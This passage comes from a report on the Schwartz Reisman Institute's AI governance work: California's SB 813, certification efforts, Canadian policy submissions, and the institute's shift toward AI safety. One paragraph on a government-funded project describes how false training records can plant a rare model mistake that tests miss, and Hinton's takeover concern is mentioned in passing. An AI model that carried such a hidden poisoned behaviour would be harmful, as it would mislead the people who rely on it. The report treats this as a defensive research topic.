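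Legislators later rewrote the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the new version created a state commission to approve "independent verification organizations", which could be companies, non-profits or academic groups. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records that the Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January 2026. The bill then passed the Assembly, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* described it as potentially the first state framework of its kind in the US.

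Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 later in 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CIO Dive quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the framework a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. By late 2026, California had a legal framework for approving verifiers but no general requirement to hire one, which Hadfield and Clark considered essential. They had suggested in their original paper that voluntary efforts by industry might come before government oversight.

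There is good evidence that SB 813 drew on Hadfield and Clark's proposal, mainly through its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* makes their argument about technical and democratic deficits in the same terms. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop in Paris where Hadfield gave the opening talk. Fathom called Hadfield "a key architect of regulatory markets" and presented its verification organisations as a version of such markets. It said similar legislation was advancing in the states but did not name any bills.

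Fathom also acknowledged that demand for independent checks was still weak and that investors were hesitant. It said typical evaluations tried only a handful of prompts, while real failures might emerge after hundreds of exchanges.

The link to SRI itself is weaker. In *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office quoted Hadfield's praise for the bill but identified her only as a professor at Johns Hopkins. The office did not mention SRI, and said the framework was based on successful models in other industries. SRI's workshop report is also unlikely to have shaped the original bill, since Hadfield was still calling the report recent in July 2025.

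Hadfield conceived the idea of regulatory markets before SRI existed and campaigned for it after leaving. She developed the AI version while leading SRI, whose main contribution was to publicise the idea and bring people together to work on it. SRI could reasonably count SB 813 among the governance designs that others had adopted, though Hadfield, Clark and Fathom deserve most of the credit.

### The search for a certification mark

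SRI's certification project aimed to help create a mark, like the safety labels on electrical goods, to show buyers that an independent body had found an AI system responsible and fair. SRI's partners were the World Economic Forum and AI Global, a non-profit that later became the Responsible AI Institute. From 2021 their working group talked to researchers, AI developers and companies that test AI.

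The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, published in April 2024, described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". Certifiers would not invest in tests until customers wanted certificates, and customers had little reason to want certificates that did not yet mean much. The group also noted that researchers had counted more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, so developers could choose whichever suited them.

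The group's first recommendation was that governments state what certification should achieve and hire people who understand it. Governments could then approve or license certifiers, as in a regulatory market. Arai and Jankovic wrote in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* that the people who write technical standards should not choose society's goals. The group also wanted governments and large companies to create demand by favouring certified systems when they buy AI. It thought a large agency would help even by giving informal notice of a future requirement.

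Its other recommendations dealt with the difficulty of certifying AI. Existing certificates usually cover either a company's procedures or a product. AI needs both, because a company with good procedures can still build a biased model, and a model that passes a test may behave differently after an update. Many products also contain models from other suppliers, trained on more data than anyone can properly document. The group called for certificates covering both procedures and products, research into better tests, and clearer rules about which company in a supply chain is responsible for what. Until better tests existed, certifiers could examine how developers manage risk and keep monitoring their systems.

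Insurance was perhaps the most promising development the group described. Armilla had begun offering warranties on the performance and fairness of AI systems, backed by large reinsurers. An insurer has to pay when it misjudges a system, whereas a regulator funded by fees may profit from being lenient.

When the group reported, after more than two years of work, it had not produced a mark. SRI's list of publications runs to September 2026 and includes no later report on certification. The project may have helped others think about certification, but it does not seem to have produced the mark the group hoped for.

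### Advice on standards and existing rules

SRI's work for the Standards Council of Canada, the national body that promotes voluntary standards, has a clearer record of use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023) surveyed AI standards around the world, with help from INQ Law, to inform the council's group on AI and data governance. *Discerning signal from noise* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2023) summarises the institute's advice that Canada should send more people to the international committees that write AI standards, and help small companies and Indigenous peoples take part. It also advises Canada to concentrate on areas such as bias and risk management, and to learn from projects abroad such as Singapore's AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems.

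This is somewhat at odds with Hadfield and Clark's view that standards bodies should not regulate discrimination. They criticised an international technical report that offers statistical measures of bias, because courts and elected governments normally decide what counts as discrimination. Wider participation would make standards bodies more representative but not accountable to voters. Standards could still help measure results once a government had decided what it wanted.

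The council said the survey would inform its work. Its AI and data group builds on the survey, according to the AI Governance Tracker, a website that follows AI policy. Two of the group's leaders, Philip Dawson and Ashley Casovan, also contributed to SRI's certification report. The survey therefore reached people who could use it, though some already worked with SRI.

In November 2023 SRI researchers wrote a policy brief for CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, on how AI disrupts existing regulation. Hadfield and Clark later cited it for the argument that governments have focused too much on new harms such as biased algorithms. AI can also undermine existing rules that work well. For example, a regulator may approve a medical device after testing it once, but a device that keeps learning may behave differently a year later. SRI's publication list does not record whether any government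 acted on the brief.

### What people in 21 countries thought

SRI's plan assumed that the public would want better regulation of AI. In late 2023, SRI and a University of Toronto laboratory that studies political behaviour surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries about this, in 12 languages. Peter Loewen led the project, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024). He has since become a dean at Cornell University.

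The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* gives the main results from nearly 24,000 responses. Half of respondents supported the development of AI. People in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were especially positive, while those in France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the most negative. About 73% thought they understood what AI was, but only 30% had heard of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI.

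Survey respondents preferred technology companies as the regulators of AI, yet only 21% said they trusted those companies to regulate themselves. Some may have wanted the companies' expertise without giving them the final say, which would fit a regulatory market quite well. But many may also have had no settled view, so that their answers depended on the wording of the question. In its accounts of the survey, SRI does not name a government that used the results.

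## A stronger emphasis on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

Gillian Hadfield stepped down as director of SRI at the end of 2023 and finished her term as Schwartz Reisman Chair the following June. David Lie, who had designed safe sharing sites with Lisa Austin, became director on 1 July 2024 for a four-year term. On the same day, two Toronto computer scientists, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, became Schwartz Reisman Chairs for five years. Both work on AI safety, the research and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm from very capable ones.

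Under the terms that the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) published in 2021, the director also held the chair, a professorship that the founding gift funds. Now two safety researchers hold chairs, and neither has to run SRI, which has a separate director.

In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Lie said that one of his top priorities was to make SRI and the university the main place in Canada, and perhaps the world, for AI safety research and discussion. He expected AI systems to behave in ways nobody had anticipated. Security researchers spend their careers studying such failures, and he thought their methods would be critical.

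Duvenaud explained how such a centre might influence governments. SRI would host visitors and work with lawyers, economists and civil society groups, and in time its members would gain expertise in the subject and a reputation for it. Officials would then have someone credible to ask when a policy question came up. Under the 2021 plan, by contrast, SRI would develop a new form of regulation and then persuade governments to try it.

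On 6 March 2025, the federal government created a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group and appointed both Lie and Duvenaud, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The group advises the government and the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose research council includes Sheila McIlraith. The new SRI had had only eight months to build a reputation, so the government probably chose Lie and Duvenaud for work they had done before 2024. Their seats on the group give them access to officials, but officials don't have to follow their advice.

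### The plan for 2025 to 2028

SRI's second strategic plan has three themes: safe AI systems, data integrity and the social effects of technology. Its priorities for pursuing them are interdisciplinary research, turning findings into policy, and stronger global leadership in AI governance. The table compares both with the 2021 plan.

| Subject | In the 2021 plan | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | Part of a guiding question, with no objective of its own | First of the three themes |
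| Data | The main example of what holds back AI for social good | A theme of its own |
| Interdisciplinary research | An objective | A priority |
| Regulation | An objective, with regulatory markets as a key direction | Broader priorities of policy influence and leadership in governance |
| AI for social good | An objective | Still a research area, but not one of the three themes |
| Biotechnology | Expected in SRI's second five years | No listed project |

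The word "integrity" suggests that SRI's concerns about data have changed. In 2021 its main complaint was that hospitals and governments could not share enough of it. Integrity is a security concern about whether anyone has corrupted the data.

The themes are broad enough to cover most of SRI's earlier work, so its publications better show which topics received less attention. SRI lists no report on certification or regulatory markets after the two projects that began under Hadfield. Of the six policy articles it lists from July 2024 onwards, three deal with particular products: "griefbots" that imitate the dead, AI companions and therapy chatbots. The therapy brief outlines how Canada could regulate chatbots that might mislead vulnerable users. The other three discuss what a Canadian AI safety institute might look like, what comes after Canada's failed AI bill, and the need for science in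 digital innovation. SRI's policy work seems to have moved from inventing a new kind of regulator towards commenting on particular products and government plans.

SRI has not yet made the expected move into biotechnology. Its second five years began in 2024, and none of its listed research initiatives covers the subject. The closest work is in Karina Vold's philosophy laboratory, which studies brain-computer interfaces, and in a privacy discussion group, which covers neurotechnology. A University of Toronto fundraising page, *Ensure technology serves the public good*, still lists who should decide how people use gene editing among SRI's concerns. SRI has until 2029 to take up biotechnology, but Lie's priorities make that look unlikely.

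### How far the institute changed

The change is largest in the leadership. Hadfield was a lawyer and economist. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*, the director now comes from computer engineering, and both chairs and the associate director, McIlraith, come from computer science.

The mix of fields among the research leads changed less. Three of the first eight came from computer science or engineering, as did three of the eight for 2025–26 (McIlraith, Ashton Anderson and Nisarg Shah). The others in the later group included Anna Su from law, Michael Inzlicht from psychology, Avery Slater from English and Vold from the history and philosophy of science. But the original group had two political scientists, and the 2025–26 group had none. This could matter for an institute that wants to change laws, since political scientists study why governments adopt some ideas and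 ignore others.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects* describes projects that range well beyond safety in the narrow sense. Inzlicht is studying people who use AI as a therapist, companion or coach. Shah is building free software that condenses a large set of public statements into a few representative ones, with a mathematical guarantee of how well they represent the whole. A government with thousands of replies to a consultation could use it to avoid hearing only the loudest respondents. Su convenes a network of scholars, officials and civil society groups on how AI strains human rights law, which assumes that humans make the decisions. The network will meet monthly until winter 2027 and hold a workshop that summer.

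SRI was already working on AI safety before 2024. The 2021 plan included the question of how to keep AI in line with human values, and an SRI discussion group has met about once a month since that year to discuss safety research. In May 2024, before Lie took over, Hadfield, McIlraith and Geoffrey Hinton were among 25 experts who warned in the journal *Science* that the world was unprepared for AI's risks. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science.

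Different parts of the University of Toronto also describe SRI differently. *Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI)*, a page on the university's defence research website, puts safe and aligned AI first. *Meet the Moment*, which sets out the president's commitments, gives SRI a part in research on the human side of AI adoption, such as job transitions, equity and public trust. Lie's emphasis on safety seems to have changed who leads SRI and which grants it highlights, while much of the older programme continued.

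### Safety research for people who use AI

The largest of those grants, worth C$5.6 million, funds a project on safe and secure AI. One of the project's two funders is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Lie and his colleagues start from the idea that safety depends on every stage of building a system, from collecting data to running the finished product. Someone who slips false records into a training set may teach a model to make a mistake only in rare circumstances. Tests of the finished model can easily miss that mistake, and protecting the computers that run the model does not remove it. The team is therefore working on checks at each stage, methods for training models where reliable data is scarce, and guidelines to help organisations comply with regulation.

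This gives SRI's research a shorter route to being used than the 2021 plan did. In 2023, CSE and the federal research council NSERC agreed to fund research on four topics of strategic importance to the agency and the government, and Lie's project is the first of the four. The government had therefore said, before the research began, that it wanted the answers. Lie pointed out that CSE traditionally gives little money to academic research and took the grant as a sign of how seriously Canada regards the subject. But an intelligence agency will naturally care more about tampering and reliability than about, say, whether governments should use AI to watch people, so a project it helps to fund is unlikely to take up that second question.

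McIlraith's project on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is aimed at smaller organisations. A clinic that buys an agent to book appointments, for example, did not build the underlying model and has no staff who could retrain it, but it still has to obey health privacy law. McIlraith and two postdoctoral researchers are developing ways for such buyers to limit what an agent may do according to social norms and the rules of their sector and jurisdiction. A federally backed AI safety programme funds the work. The approach is close to the 2021 idea of joining technical tools to legal rules, and it could help even without new legislation.

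### Life after human-level AI, and the meaning of trust

Duvenaud's workshops concern a much more distant future. They start from the assumption that people can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and cover what would happen to economies, culture and government afterwards. Most research on catastrophic risk is about how to keep control, but a society that managed this could still distribute the benefits of AI very badly.

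The first workshop took place in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. A second followed in San Diego that December, alongside NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and a third was held at Lighthaven in 2026. Speakers have come from Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, among others. Duvenaud wants to build a research community on the subject, so the series continues the field-building of the 2021 plan under another name. Holding workshops at the largest technical conferences is a sensible way to reach people who build AI, but economists and political scientists, whose subjects the workshops depend on, have less reason to be there.

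Beth Coleman, another research lead, has been working on a more immediate problem, public trust in AI. Officials often say they want the public to trust AI without agreeing on what trust means. SRI held a roundtable on this in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris (University of Toronto, *How do we build trust in AI?*, 2025). Coleman led the resulting white paper, which appeared in June 2026 and treats trust as a problem for many disciplines as well as engineering.

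People may trust an AI system that is not trustworthy, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, or distrust one that is, such as a medical tool that works well. Better engineering alone fixes neither problem. Coleman's working group, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group*, studies both trust and trustworthiness and has 65 participants from universities, companies, government and civil society. It is developing shared concepts and case studies that officials might use when they write rules. Such influence can be real, but it is slow and very hard to trace, because people rarely cite the source of a widely adopted definition.

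### The 2026 submission on transparency

SRI made its most direct recent attempt to shape federal policy at an unfavourable time for supporters of a general AI law. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in Parliament in early 2025. The national AI strategy of June 2026 did not revive it, and the government chose to rely on a wider mix of policies and more specific laws, according to the law firm Aird & Berlis.

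That July the government opened a consultation on transparency. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) asked about five matters:

- detecting content that AI has generated
- letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- giving clear and consistent information about what systems can do and how developers built them
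- tracking serious incidents
- tracking what AI agents do

The Schwartz Reisman Institute replied with nine recommendations, which drew on the work of 20 researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. It mainly argued that the government should treat transparency as "information infrastructure". The phrase suggests records that regulators, buyers and researchers can all use, rather than notices that users click through without reading.

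Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, took a more legislative approach. His *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) proposed a law requiring AI companies to publish their policies on safety and on when they escalate dangerous cases, disclose the works in their training data, and report each year on demands from governments and police for users' data. Geist argued that the government's privacy bill was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. His proposal has the advantage that anyone can later check whether Parliament passed it. SRI drew on more disciplines, but if the federal government improves its information about AI in a few years, it may be difficult to tell whether SRI contributed.

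The consultation closed on 23 September 2026, and SRI has not announced a government response. In its discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had already said that the government was spending $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and was developing a "Trusted AI Certification". SRI's certification group had urged governments in 2024 to take the lead on certification. The government's plan is therefore encouraging for SRI, though many others had also called for certification.

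SRI's researchers have also argued over who should check the most capable models. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. Lie and Bruce Schneier, a security expert and visiting fellow, responded with an opinion article, which SRI introduced by asking who decides when AI is too dangerous. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist affiliated with SRI, wants universities to test powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. Universities would need early access, which companies could refuse unless a law required it.

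### Influence through the public

All of these routes depend on officials or companies being willing to listen. The 2021 plan did not include a way to respond when a government understands a proposal and still declines it. Geoffrey Hinton's advocacy provides one. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI in earnest. He is now SRI's strategic advisor, and SRI is the university's base for his work on safety.

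Hinton distinguishes three dangers of AI: misuse by people, job losses, and a takeover by AI itself. He thinks politicians will act only if an informed public provides a "counter pressure", and he complains that companies put 99 per cent of their investment into making models smarter and only one per cent into safety. In January 2026 the university announced US$700,000 for this work from Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds global health and preparation for advanced AI. According to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), the money lets Hinton choose the events where he can do the most good. He has appeared on *60 Minutes* and Jon Stewart's podcast, and with the US senator Bernie Sanders.

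Grosse argues that Hinton's long record of connecting AI with human cognition makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss the risks as speculation. That seems right about how AI might behave, but his expertise is less relevant to which laws would help. His audience of millions is also due more to his Nobel Prize than to SRI. SRI can add colleagues with specific proposals, which matter because politicians can easily avoid acting when a worried public does not know what to ask for.

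Kaitlyn Regehr's campaign has a similar aim but focuses on children and young people. Regehr, who studies digital culture at University College London, became SRI's first Global Fellow in August 2026. Her project, Responsible Intelligence, Safety and Education (RISE), aims to work through research universities around the world and follows what SRI calls a public health model. In SRI's *Kaitlyn Regehr appointed as inaugural SRI Global Fellow*, she described knowledge about AI as a shared public responsibility, presumably in the way that campaigns against smoking did not rely on smokers alone. Families, teachers and elected officials would learn how AI influences young people, and some would then press for new laws.

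SRI credits Regehr's research with contributing to the UK's Online Safety Act, and she has advised members of both houses of the British Parliament. SRI planned to launch RISE publicly in late 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

### Ties to AI companies and donors

When Grosse and Duvenaud became chairs, both were working at Anthropic. Duvenaud has since finished an extended sabbatical there, while Grosse remains on its alignment team and divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley. SRI had a tie to an AI company before, through Hadfield, who was affiliated with OpenAI early in her time as director.

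There is a good case for these arrangements. Companies build the most capable models and seldom let outsiders examine them closely. Grosse, for instance, traces a model's unexpected behaviour to the training data that caused it, which is difficult without access to the data or the model. Someone who has worked inside a company can also tell officials which safety tests are practical and which only seem so.

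The worry is mainly about priorities and does not assume that anyone is dishonest. People tend to work on problems that their colleagues find important. A researcher at an AI company will probably think more about how to make powerful systems safe than about whether the company should build them. Grosse himself valued universities for research that might not be on a company's "critical path". Duvenaud has a more direct conflict when he advises the government on AI safety, because the resulting rules could bind his former employer and its competitors. SRI openly states both men's connections to Anthropic, but its leadership page mentions no rule about when they should withdraw from a discussion.

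SRI has been open to criticism of the industry. It hosted the journalist Karen Hao, who called for stronger accountability and for AI that uses fewer resources, and Papernot's proposal would subject Anthropic's models to outside tests. These are reasons to doubt that the companies control what SRI's members say. The companies could still have a subtler influence on which problems the chairs choose, and that concern is harder to dismiss because both chairs have ties to the same company.

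Donors also have a voice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Advisory Board* lists eight members for 2024–26, including Heather Reisman and Robert Prichard, a former president of the university and a director of Schwartz's firm, Onex. Two others worked for technology companies: Marian Croak, a vice president at Google, and Richard Sutton, a research scientist at Keen Technologies. In 2021, by comparison, four of the 11 members worked for AI developers. The board only gives advice, and the Council of Deans has the final say.

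In 2026 SRI appointed a new Advisory Board and its first Scientific Advisory Committee to help carry out the 2025–28 plan. The institute described the members as leaders in AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry. A scientific committee could be a useful check on the chairs' choice of problems if enough of its members have no stake in the companies and feel free to disagree with them.
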